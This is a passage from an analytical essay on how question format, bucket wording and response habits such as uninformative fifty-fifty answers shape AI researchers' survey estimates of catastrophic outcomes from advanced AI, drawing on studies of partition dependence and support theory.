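Suleymanov's model avoids the minimum. In it, people want to report something close to their belief but also prefer to remain noncommittal, which means keeping the shares fairly even. The reported share of each option is then

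answer = s^λ / (sum of s^λ over all the options)

where λ is a number that measures how faithfully people report their beliefs. At λ = 1 they report them exactly, and at λ = 0 they give equal shares. In between, small probabilities go up, but a belief of zero stays at zero.

This formula can also reproduce the 2023 means if we treat them as one person's answers and set λ to almost exactly one half. At that value, people answer in proportion to the square roots of their beliefs, so we can recover the beliefs by squaring the five bucket means and rescaling them to add up to 100.

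| Bucket | Mean answer, 2023 | Belief, weighted-average model | Belief, Suleymanov's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| On balance good | 29% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 21.3% | 19.9% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 17.4% | 14.6% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5.5% | 3.7% |

With a belief of 3.7 percent, the formula gives a direct answer of 16.3 percent, almost the same as the observed 16.2 percent. The two models fit the same means equally well, but their estimates of what respondents believe differ by a third. The published means don't show which correction is better, or whether any correction is needed.

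Suleymanov's formula doesn't solve the problem with the medians, though. If λ is one half, someone whose five answers were in proportion to the 2023 medians of 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5 should give about 12 percent in the direct format, but the actual median was 5 percent.

Suleymanov tested the formula on data from an earlier experiment about coin flips, where the correct probabilities are known. A single value of λ improved the fit overall but made it worse for some partitions, so Suleymanov let λ vary with the partition, reasoning that people may be more confident about a broad event than about its parts. If the pull can differ between the two AI questions, their two means are not enough to work out both pulls and the belief.

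### A pull on some people only

The models could still be right about some respondents. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) reports two studies that asked for a lower and an upper probability instead of one number. The suggested partition had two kinds of effect, one of which was more consistent with a mixture of different groups of respondents than with a shift in everyone's answers.

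For the AI data, a mean pull of 0.24 could reflect a strong pull on a minority of respondents and none on the rest. In the extreme case, 24 percent of respondents would divide the total equally, giving 20 percent to the worst bucket and 50 percent in the direct format, while everyone else reported their belief. This would change the medians little or not at all. It would also leave the share of respondents at or above 10 percent unchanged, because the equal dividers would exceed 10 percent in both formats, but the observed share was 9 points higher in the direct format.

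Less extreme mixtures can fit, such as one in which 30 percent of respondents have a pull of 0.6, 15 percent have a pull of 0.4 and the rest have none. The people with the weaker pull could then put 8 or 9 percent in the worst bucket but would have to answer at least 20 percent in the direct format. But a model that allows any mixture is hard to refute with summary figures, and another explanation needs fewer assumptions.

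### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. In surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, implausibly many respondents answer 50 percent. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that this excess disappeared when they offered a response scale with explicit options. They concluded that when some people have to supply their own number, they write "50" to express uncertainty rather than a probability of one half.

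Later research supports this reading. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked what they meant by their answers. People who answered 50 percent were more likely than others to say they had no idea or that no one could know.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to type a number or click on a line running from 0 to 100 percent. Some of those who clicked also saw a magnified view of the area around their answer. Both versions of the line reduced the number of 0, 50 and 100 percent answers, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers.

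Experts who habitually write "50" can do so much more easily on the direct question about AI than on the allocation question, because nobody can write "50" in all five buckets and keep the total at 100. If a minority wrote "50" only in the direct format, the mean would be much higher in that format, while the median would barely differ.

We can calculate how large this minority would have to be if we assume that the bucket answers reflect what people believe, and that people who write "50" to mean "I don't know" are otherwise typical. They would then put an average of 9 percent in the worst bucket, so writing "50" raises their answers by 41 points on average. To raise the mean across all respondents by 7.2 points, they would have to make up 7.2 / 41, or about 18 percent, of respondents.

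This assumption also predicts two results that were not used in the calculation. In the allocation question, 62 percent of respondents gave the worst bucket less than 10 percent. If 18 percent of them switched to 50, the share giving at least 10 percent would rise from 38 to 49 percent, close to the observed 47. About 35 percent would still answer below 5 percent, and 51 percent below 10 percent. The median would therefore be at least 5 but less than 10 percent, and because people favor round numbers, it could easily stay at exactly 5. The fifty-fifty account therefore fits the published figures better than a pull on everyone's answers does.

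Still, 18 percent is a lot for this group, because uninformative 50s are most common among people who struggle with numbers, and few machine learning researchers do. In Ding and Feldman's sample of the general public, between 10 and 19 percent of the yes-or-no group gave answers from 45 to 55 percent to the questions about Sunday, lacrosse and IBM, and some of those people presumably meant what they wrote. But the fate of humanity is much harder to predict than next week's weather, so even numerate people may feel that they have no idea. The habit of giving uninformative 50s could explain part of the gap, and order or differences in meaning could explain the rest.

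### What the individual answers could show

The individual answers from 2023 could help separate these explanations. The simplest check is to count the answers of exactly 50 percent in the direct format and compare that count with the counts at 40 and 60. If the fifty-fifty account explains the whole gap, about 18 percent of respondents should have answered 50 without meaning it, in addition to those who meant it. A moderate pull would produce many answers between 10 and 40 percent, with no special peak at 50.

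A peak at 50 alone would not show that people meant "I don't know", because people who divide the total equally also answer 50. Those people would put about 20 percent in each of the five buckets. Someone who put 3 percent in the worst bucket but answered 50 to the direct question is more likely to have meant "I don't know", although they might also have changed their mind or been thinking of a different event.

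Another test is to leave out everyone who answered exactly 50 and compare the two means for the remaining people. The gap should nearly disappear if the fifty-fifty account is right and persist if there is a moderate pull instead. But this also removes people who sincerely believe the chance is one half, which would shrink the gap somewhat even if the account were wrong. Keeping the people who answered 50 and also put a large share in the worst bucket could limit this problem.

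Strong partition dependence pulls all five answers toward 20 percent, so the people with the most even buckets should show the largest increase in the direct format. If the increase is just as large among people who put 80 percent in one bucket, the number of options is probably not the main cause.

In a new survey, researchers could ask whether an answer of 50 percent is a real estimate or means that the respondent doesn't know. In a 2018 experiment, Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked half of the respondents a follow-up question after some estimates. Two of the four options described the answer as a relatively good estimate, and the other two were "I actually have no idea about the chances" and "No one can know the chances". Asking the same question after ESPAI's direct question would identify most of the uninformative 50s.

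### Correcting the answers

The right correction depends on the cause. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, proposed redistributing excess answers of 50 over other values. They compared typed answers with answers on a visual scale and found that people who write "50" to mean "no idea" will probably choose any number between 0 and 100 when shown the scale.

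Redistributing the excess answers of 50 percent makes the distribution look more natural, but it may not change the mean. If those answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, their average is still 50, so the AI mean would stay near 16 percent. Lowering it would require leaving those people out or replacing their answers with an estimate from other information, such as the percentages they assigned to the buckets.

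Clemen and Ulu developed a method that uses subtraction to address partition dependence. Suppose a researcher with a pull of 0.2 toward an ignorance prior of 50 percent assigns a 2 percent chance to "extremely bad" and an 18 percent chance to "on balance bad". Asked directly about an outcome that is "on balance bad" or worse, the researcher answers 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20, or 26 percent. Asked directly about "on balance bad" alone, the researcher answers 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 18, or 24.4 percent. The ignorance prior adds 10 points to both answers, so subtracting the second from the first removes it and leaves 1.6 points.

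That difference, 1.6 points, is still too small, because it is 0.8 times the belief. But the differences for all five buckets, calculated the same way, add up to 80 points instead of 100, so dividing 1.6 by 80 percent gives the original belief of 2 percent. Clemen and Ulu call the underlying property interior additivity, because the probabilities of parts add up as long as one works with differences inside the range of possibilities. They reported preliminary evidence that their method reduces partition dependence.

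The method works better for estimating the chance of rain than the chance of extinction, because most people would round both 26 and 24.4 percent to 25, and the estimate for the worst bucket would then be zero. The method also requires the pull to be equally strong in both questions, which Suleymanov's results call into doubt.

Earlier answers can also distort later ones. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (2016), Prava, Clemen and colleagues modeled each answer as a mixture of the expert's belief, the ignorance prior and two earlier answers that serve as anchors. They applied the model to two sets of expert judgments to estimate how much each element contributed. The amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same page. Some bias remained even with careful questionnaire design, so they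 recommend correcting the answers afterward with a model.

Anchoring matters for ESPAI because everyone saw the buckets before the direct question. Suppose each person's direct answer moved a quarter of the way back toward the number they had given the worst bucket. Without that shift, the gap would have been 9.6 points instead of the observed 7.2. The implied pull would rise from 0.24 to 0.32, and the implied average belief would fall from 5.5 to 3.8 percent. A correction that ignores this carryover could be too small. Two means are not enough to estimate the carryover, the pull and the belief together.

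Asking for ranges instead of single numbers does not reliably solve this problem. In the 2009 studies, the lower and upper probabilities also depended on the suggested partition. Some participants widened their range to cover the answers both partitions would suggest, so a range can at least show that someone is unsure how to divide the possibilities.

The most informative approach is to ask random groups about the same event, giving each group a different number of options. Suleymanov did something similar with the coin-flip data, inferring people's beliefs from their answers to two-option questions and using those beliefs to predict their answers when the outcomes were divided differently. These predictions were more accurate than predictions based on the true coin-flip probabilities.

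ESPAI could give some respondents three buckets: good, neutral or somewhat bad, and extremely bad. If the pull toward an even split is 0.24 and the average belief is 5.5 percent, the mean for "extremely bad" should be 0.24 × 33.3 + 0.76 × 5.5, or about 12.2 percent. Suleymanov's formula gives the same figure, so this version could not decide between the two models. But it could test both against the fifty-fifty account, under which the mean should stay near 9 percent because "50" is no longer an obvious way to say "I don't know" with three buckets.

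## What the wording and order of the buckets convey

An equal share depends only on how many options a question lists, but people also respond to what the options describe. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities.

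### Support theory

In this theory, every description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. When someone compares description A with an alternative B, and exactly one of them must be true,

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use homicide to show how support depends on detail. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" describe the same deaths, but the longer version lists the parts. Replacing one description with a list of its parts or causes is known as unpacking, and the theory assumes that it never lowers support:

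s(homicide) ≤ s(acquaintance or stranger) ≤ s(acquaintance) + s(stranger)

A list can remind people of cases they would have overlooked, or make familiar cases more prominent. In Rottenstreich and Tversky's 1997 refinement, support can rise further when people judge each part separately.

Suppose a researcher's support is 5 for "an AI catastrophe" and 95 for "no AI catastrophe", which gives a catastrophe a probability of 5 percent. If the question unpacks "an AI catastrophe" into loss of control, misuse and other causes, support for it might rise to 8, and the probability becomes 8 / 103, or 7.8 percent. If the question instead unpacks "no AI catastrophe" and raises support for that to 150, the probability of a catastrophe falls to 5 / 155, or 3.2 percent.

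The allocation question unpacks the alternative by listing four ways for HLMI to turn out less than extremely bad, whereas the direct question names none of them. Support theory therefore predicts a higher answer to the direct question, which matches the 2023 means.

### Cars that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagrams had four to eight branches, such as "battery charge insufficient", "fuel system defective" and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw seven branches and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. Another group saw the diagram without three of those branches.

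The mechanics in the second group should have counted failures from the missing causes under "all other problems". But both mechanics and college students were quite insensitive to what was missing. Presenting one branch as two also made it seem more important.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people assign too little probability to "all other problems" in a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch covers a cause, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Experts already know that AI might turn out well, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the AI results. Uncertainty about what each bucket covers is more relevant, since the AI buckets are not clearly separated.

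### Doctors and unnamed alternatives

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found a similar effect among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. A random half divided 100 percent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also included appendicitis and two other conditions. "None of the above" averaged 50 percent on the short list, while the three added conditions and "none of the above" together averaged 69 percent on the long one. Gastroenteritis averaged 31 percent on the short list and 16 percent on the long one.

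The doctors gave the other possibilities odds of 50 to 50, or 1, with the short list and 69 to 31, or 2.2, with the long list. Leaving those possibilities mostly unnamed therefore cut their odds to about 45 percent of what they were with the long list.

The same calculation for the mean AI estimates from 2023 gives odds against catastrophe of 91 to 9, or 10.1 to 1, in the allocation question and 83.8 to 16.2, or 5.2 to 1, in the direct question. The alternatives to catastrophe would therefore have had about 51 percent as much weight when they were unnamed as when they were listed as buckets. If both questions are about the same event and the group means are treated as one person's answers, discounting the unnamed alternatives slightly less than the doctors did would be enough to produce the whole gap.

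Discounting of that strength also fails to match the medians. It would turn a bucket answer of 5 percent into a direct answer of about 9 percent, but both medians were 5 percent. Unlike a fixed pull toward equal shares, it would leave an answer of zero at zero, so it can account for the many very low answers. It could match the medians as well only if some respondents discounted much more strongly than others.

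### Ordered outcomes, one at a time

Redelmeier and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the AI case because its outcomes form a scale. They asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, chosen at random.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves the hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
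| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Naming one stretch of the timeline seems to have drawn the physicians' attention to it at the expense of the rest. Forgetfulness cannot explain this total, since everyone knows that a patient may live for a shorter or longer time. The physicians might also have taken the question as a hint that the outcome was fairly likely, but they knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated the share of couples with a given number of children, and the last digit of each person's phone number determined that number. The estimates for the different numbers still added up to more than 100 percent.

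The excess disappeared when only two outcomes were possible. Among 149 medical students, half gave the heart patient a 78 percent chance of surviving his hospital stay, and the other half gave him a 21 percent chance of dying during it. So people don't simply overrate whatever a question asks about. If AI researchers are similar, asking them for the probability that humanity avoids extinction and disempowerment should give a mean near 84 percent, which is 100 percent minus their mean answer when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment.

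AI Impacts could repeat the physicians' experiment by asking each of five random groups of researchers about a different bucket. Support theory predicts that the groups' estimates would total well above 100 percent. A pull toward equal shares predicts the same, so the test could not distinguish the two explanations, but a total near 100 percent would be evidence against both.

Koehler and colleagues found that the excess over 100 percent also depends on the evidence. They asked 115 students and staff at Stanford to estimate the probability that a student was majoring in each of four social sciences, based on one course the student had taken. Only 7 gave probabilities that totaled 100 percent or less. The total was higher when the course was statistics, which fits all four subjects, than when it was French literature, which fits none of them well. Evidence in favor of every option apparently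 made each one look more likely when people considered the options separately.

Progress in AI may make both very good and very bad outcomes easier to believe in, which could widen the gap between the formats. The gap did grow between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out, but the direct mean barely rose, and most of the growth came from a fall in the bucket mean. For AI progress to explain that fall, it would have to have supported the other four buckets more than the worst one.

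Unpacking can also lower estimates. Hadjichristidis and colleagues found in 1999 that students gave a higher probability to "death from a natural cause" than to a version that listed unlikely causes. Naming far-fetched AI scenarios could likewise make a catastrophe seem less likely.

### A part more likely than the whole

ESPAI's three versions of the direct question provide a cleaner test of wording than the buckets do, because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random.

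| Event in the direct question, 2023 | Answers | Mean | Standard error, in points | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 0.6 | 5% |
| Catastrophe from human inability to control AI | 661 | 19.4% | 1.0 | 10% |
| Catastrophe from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 0.9 | 5% |

AI advances could cause a catastrophe through misuse as well as through loss of control of an advanced AI system, so the event in the second row is only part of the event in the first. Yet the second row's mean estimate was 3.2 points higher.

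The two groups are independent, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.63² + 1.01²), or 1.2 points. The difference is 2.7 times that. If the true means were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 7 times in 1,000. The 2022 survey had much smaller groups but found a difference in the same direction, with means of 20.5 and 15.7 percent. Weighting the two rounds by their precision gives a difference of 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1, which would occur by chance about once in 600 times. Coherent respondents would have given the part an equal or lower mean, so assuming equal means, if anything, overstates how easily chance could explain the results.

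The 2023 results support Grace's explanation for the odd pair of medians, that different people answered the two questions and that the middle respondent was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. About 47 percent of respondents answered at least 10 percent in the plain version, and 51 percent did in the version about control. That difference was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent, but its standard error is 2.4 points, so it could be due to chance.

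But the divide between 5 and 10 percent cannot explain a gap in the means, and the standard error already accounts for different people having answered. Answers to the questions also differ among more worried respondents. Grace and colleagues report the interquartile range, the distance between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list. In both years, it was 19 points for the plain version and 29 for the version about control. In the plain version, the lower of those two answers can't be above the median of 5 percent, so the upper one was at most 24 percent. In the version about control, the lower answer can't be below zero, so the upper one was at least 29 percent.

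### Why naming a cause might raise the answer

Support theory fits this result only loosely. Unpacking lists the parts of an event, while this version of the question replaced the whole event with one part. The theory requires the parts together to have at least as much support as the whole. It allows a single part to have more support than the whole, but doesn't predict that this will happen.

The result looks more like the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed event to be more likely than a broader one that contains it. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes how a catastrophe could happen, which makes it easier to imagine, whereas respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to work that out themselves.

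Some respondents may also have misread the question, which asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" or something similar. A hurried reader could assume the inability and estimate only the chance that it causes extinction. Someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance of losing control, and a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if that happens, should answer 10 percent but would answer 25 percent on this reading. The answer would be wrong even though the person's beliefs about the probabilities are coherent.

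Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations with a follow-up survey that splits the question into steps. They would ask for the chance that humans cannot control advanced AI, then for the chance of catastrophe if they cannot, and multiply the answers. If misreading is the cause, answers to the original question should be closer to the second answer than to the product. Researchers could also ask another random group about catastrophe "from loss of control, misuse or any other effect of AI advances". Support theory predicts a higher mean for this wording than for the plain version, although both describe the same event.

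The version with the 100-year limit also covers only part of the plain event, and here the averages are coherent, with a mean 1.8 points lower than in the plain version. That would imply that respondents place about 89 percent of the risk within the next century, which is reasonable for people who mostly expect HLMI by then. But the difference is only 1.7 times its standard error, so the means alone don't rule out that respondents ignored the time limit. The share answering at least 10 percent is better evidence that some noticed it, because it was almost 6 points lower than in the plain version, a difference of more than twice its standard error.

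Naming a cause raised the answers, but adding a time limit didn't. This may be because a time limit rules out possibilities without suggesting how the outcome could happen. That is only a plausible guess, since there is just one example of each kind.

### What "extremely bad" covers

The worst bucket's label, "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", also gives an example. The example could lower answers if respondents treat extinction as the standard and leave out anything milder, or raise them if it brings to mind an outcome respondents would otherwise have ignored. Every ESPAI round since 2016 has used the same label, so the results can't show which effect is stronger.

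Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' FAQ that it is "not entirely clear what sort of 'extremely bad outcomes' experts imagine", and lists this among the survey's main weaknesses. Her impression is that AI researchers often express more concern about other problems than about extinction, and she warns that summarizing the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

The number of zeros suggests that some respondents read the label narrowly. Grace reports that 25 percent of respondents in 2022 gave the worst bucket no probability. Zero is a more surprising answer if the bucket includes lasting dictatorships than if it contains only extinction, since 73 percent of the respondents Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. But some of the zeros may stand for a small fraction of a percent, and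 the question about concern covered only the next thirty years.

The best bucket's label gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as its example of an extremely good outcome, a phrase that could also describe a world that is merely good on balance. The worst bucket's example, extinction, is about as bad as most people can imagine. If respondents take their standards from these examples, the best bucket covers a wider range of futures than the worst. In 2023, the best bucket received a mean of 23 percent against 29 for its milder neighbor, while the worst received 9 against 18. These means fit that explanation, but they would look the same if researchers were simply optimistic.

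The three middle buckets have no examples. Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail, which would apply here too. A survey could show a random half of respondents an example for every bucket and show the other half no examples. It could also vary the example for "extremely bad", giving some people "permanent worldwide dictatorship" and others "human extinction". A large difference in their estimates would mean that the example, rather than the words "extremely bad", determines which outcomes people count in that bucket.

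AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer. It could also ask them which bucket they would choose for a dictatorship, a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, or a comfortable life under the control of machines.

### A list of options as a hint

Respondents can also infer from a list what its writer considers normal. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed this in 1985 for questions that ask people to tick one of several numerical ranges. For instance, people tend to report watching more television when the ranges start and end at higher numbers of hours. They may assume that the middle of the list describes a typical person and place themselves around it.

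Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, tested whether the same thing happens when people divide 100 percent among the ranges. They used a question from a consumer survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which lists ten ranges for inflation over the next 12 months, centered on zero. Eight of them cover rates from −12 to 12 percent, and the other two cover anything lower or higher.

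In December 2021, when US inflation was about 7 percent, Becker and colleagues gave the original list of buckets to 101 Americans and altered versions to twelve other groups of about 100 people each. Four of those versions moved every boundary up or down by the same amount.

| Position of the list | Mean forecast | Average probability of falling prices |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points lower | −0.3% | 36% |
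| 4 points lower | 4.3% | 18% |
| Original | 5.6% | 9% |
| 4 points higher | 6.6% | 6% |
| 12 points higher | 8.2% | 3% |

In the lowest version, all positive inflation rates fell into the open-ended top range, so that group's mean depends on how one treats that range. The probability of falling prices doesn't depend on this choice, and it was four times as high as with the original list.

When Becker and colleagues doubled the width of the ranges, the average uncertainty in people's forecasts (the standard deviation of each person's answer) rose from 3.1 to 6.1 points. People spread their percentages over about six ranges, whatever the width. Splitting the ranges near zero raised the probability people gave to inflation between −2 and 2 percent from 13 to 20 percent, much as splitting a branch had made a cause of car trouble seem more important.

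Education and financial knowledge did little to reduce the effect. Germany's central bank included two of the altered lists in a June 2022 household survey with 4,094 usable responses. Moving the list up by 4 points cut the probability respondents gave to falling prices to 52 percent of its original level, compared with 63 percent in the United States. The German list started with falling prices and the American one with rising prices, so the effect of moving the list does not seem to depend on which end comes first.

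Becker and colleagues next asked the Americans whether they expected prices to rise or fall, and then by how much. Moving the list had distorted the answers people gave in it, but it had no statistically significant effect on either of these later answers. In each of the four groups with a moved list, at least 93 of the 98 or 99 people expected prices to rise. This is mildly reassuring for ESPAI, where the direct question follows the buckets, though groups of about 100 are too small to rule out a modest effect on that question.

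In the journal version, *Measuring inflation expectations* (2026), Becker and colleagues conclude that such questions may severely misestimate people's true expectations. They showed that lists centered on zero distorted answers during the high inflation of 2022 and 2023 because most people's expectations lay far from the middle. One remedy is to center the ranges on each household's own forecast, and Becker, Duersch and colleagues found benefits from doing so in *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales* (2025).

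### From numbers to words

These results apply only in part to the AI buckets, which are defined by words rather than numerical boundaries. "4 to 8 percent" means the same thing wherever it appears in a list, so people whose forecasts change with the list are making a mistake. But respondents may judge what "on balance bad" covers from the buckets around it. If AI Impacts added "human extinction" as a sixth bucket, "extremely bad" would cover less than before, and respondents would be right to give it a lower probability. Answers in verbal buckets could therefore change more than answers in numerical ranges, but part of the change would come from a difference in meaning rather than a framing effect.

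Respondents can still take the list as a hint about how to answer. ESPAI's buckets are symmetrical around the neutral one, which a respondent might take to mean that a neutral outcome is the natural starting point and that good and bad outcomes deserve equal attention. Based on the inflation experiments, respondents would likely assign more probability to bad outcomes if the list had one good option and four bad ones. We can't use those experiments to estimate how much more, because the distance from "more or less neutral" to "on balance bad" has no equivalent in percentage points of inflation.

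Becker and colleagues studied the general public, who are less used to working with probabilities than AI researchers are. But professional forecasters also respond to the width of the ranges. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Glas and Hartmann in which forecasters used only slightly more ranges after a survey halved the width of each one, so their forecasts looked more certain. Inflation forecasters also have decades of data to draw on, while researchers judging the long-run effect of HLMI have none, which leaves more room for the list to influence them.

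The order of the buckets could also matter because the answers must total 100 percent. Someone who fills them in from best to worst, and has assigned 95 percent by the time only the worst is left, must either put 5 percent there or change an earlier answer. If they keep their earlier answers, the figure for "extremely bad" is whatever was left over rather than an estimate. Researchers could test whether this happens often enough to affect the results by showing a random half of respondents the buckets from worst to best.

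### Questions without ranges

Another way to avoid misleading ranges is to use quantile questions, which fix the probability and ask for the value, such as the inflation rate that a person thinks has a 5 percent chance of being exceeded. Asking for several such values gives a whole distribution without anyone choosing boundaries.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares probability and quantile forecasts from 1,147 people who completed five surveys. For each of 36 questions, the researchers collected probabilities for five set ranges and the values at five fixed probabilities from 5 to 95 percent (the quantile format). Scores from the quantile format were considerably more consistent across questions, so fewer questions were needed to measure forecasting skill reliably. But people made more errors with quantiles and more often showed signs of not understanding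 the task. Greater consistency also doesn't make the format less biased, since a person can make the same mistake every time.

ESPAI already uses both approaches to ask when HLMI will arrive. In 2023, answers to its quantile question put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away. Its other question asks for probabilities by three fixed dates, the middle one 20 years from the survey, and those answers put a 50 percent chance 34 years away. This fixed-date question is closer to one with ranges, because the dates divide the future into four periods. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

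A pull toward equal shares doesn't explain this difference. Equal shares for the four periods would make HLMI 50 percent likely within 20 years. If researchers really believe the 17-year figure, they think HLMI is more than 50 percent likely within 20 years, and a pull toward 50 percent could not take their answer below it. Yet researchers given fixed dates had a 50 percent point of 34 years, so they put the probability within 20 years below 50 percent. Either some other feature of the fixed dates lowers the probabilities, or the quantile question makes people name dates that are too early.

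Quantile questions need a numerical scale, which "good" and "bad" don't provide. A survey could instead ask how large the human population will be a century after HLMI arrives, and request the figure that has a 5 percent chance of being too high. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction by then above 5 percent should answer zero. Repeating the question for 1 and 10 percent would place most people's estimates of the probability of extinction between two limits, without listing outcomes or asking for that probability directly. This approach would miss disempowerment, which could leave billions of people alive, and it would use the format that people found harder to understand.

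## Answers with most of the probability at the two ends

A pull toward equal shares flattens a person's answer, whereas some people may believe that HLMI will turn out either wonderful or disastrous and that anything in between is unlikely. Such a person might answer 45, 5, 5, 5 and 40 percent, from the best bucket to the worst. Statisticians call this distribution U-shaped because its bar chart resembles the letter U.

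With five buckets, an answer is U-shaped if the two end buckets together get more than the three middle ones and each end bucket gets more than its neighbor. The second condition excludes an optimist who puts 90 percent in the best bucket and nothing in the worst.

### Different groups, same average

A group's average can be U-shaped even if nobody gave a U-shaped answer. Suppose respondents divide 100 percent across five buckets, from best outcome to worst. Half are optimists who answer 80, 10, 5, 3 and 2, and half are pessimists who answer 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80. The five means are 41, 6.5, 5, 6.5 and 41 percent. A group in which everyone gave those five numbers as their answer would have the same means.

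Everyone in the first group is fairly sure what will happen, but half expect one outcome and half expect the opposite. Everyone in the second group thinks it could go either way. A reader who sees only the means can't tell whether the experts disagree with each other or share the same uncertainty.

The standard deviation of the answers for the worst bucket is 39 points in the first group and zero in the second, so it would distinguish them. In less tidy data, it helps to check whether people who give more to the best bucket give less to the worst, as they do in a divided group. If some people expect extremes and others expect something in between, people who give more to one end bucket tend to give more to the other as well.

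An average can also hide U-shaped answers. Suppose a fifth of a group puts 41, 6.5, 5, 6.5 and 41 percent in five buckets, and everyone else puts 10, 35, 30, 20 and 5 percent. The means are about 16, 29, 25, 17 and 12 percent, which do not form a U shape.

The answers to ESPAI's timing questions include what appears to be a real split. AI Impacts asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one big cluster of respondents near 0 percent and another near 100 percent, so an average between the clusters describes few of them. Answers about HLMI were not strongly split. The clusters may look sharper than respondents' real opinions, because they come from curves fitted to three answers per person. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates were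 asked about dates only up to 2073, 50 years away, so their figures for 2080 and 2100 are extrapolations.

### The averages in the surveys

The table shows mean answers in percent. AI Impacts published the 2016 and 2022 means on one page and the 2023 means on another. The last four rows show the groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Both ends |
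|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 27 | 30 | 20 | 14 | 9 | 36 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 24 | 26 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 38 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 23 | 29 | 21 | 18 | 9 | 32 |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| General AI conferences | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 52 |
| Greek AI association | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 37 |
| Most cited authors | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 28 |

None of the ESPAI averages is U-shaped. In all three rounds, the two end buckets together received less than the 40 percent that an even split would give them. Grace and colleagues describe a slight shift away from extreme outcomes between 2022 and 2023, but 5 of the 6 percentage points that the end buckets lost came from the worst bucket, and the best bucket barely changed.

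The only U-shaped average, and it is barely U-shaped, comes from the 72 respondents who had attended two conferences on general AI in Oxford in December 2012. A theoretical outlook doesn't explain the U, although Müller and Bostrom contrast the "theoretical" groups from the conferences with the "technical" ones. The philosophy conference group's average wasn't U-shaped, and Müller and Bostrom say the vast majority of the general AI participants do technical work. The paper gives only means for this question, so it doesn't show whether individual respondents put high probabilities on both ends or some favored one end and others the opposite end.

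Grace reports that the share of surveyed machine learning researchers who gave the worst bucket at least 50 percent rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. Those 9 percent contributed at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the 2022 mean, or about a third. The distribution is lopsided, with a small group of very worried researchers rather than two camps of similar size.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors that also suggests mild views dominate. About where "we will land with AI in the end", 52 percent were somewhat optimistic, 15 percent somewhat pessimistic, 20 percent extremely optimistic and 2 percent extremely pessimistic. But the professors chose a word for their attitude rather than giving probabilities, and someone who expects either paradise or extinction might well choose "somewhat optimistic".

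### Hopes and fears in the same answer

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 64 percent of respondents gave a probability above zero to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". The 68 percent who found good outcomes more likely than bad ones were net optimists, and 48 percent of them gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5 percent. Among net pessimists, 59 percent gave at least 5 percent to "extremely good".

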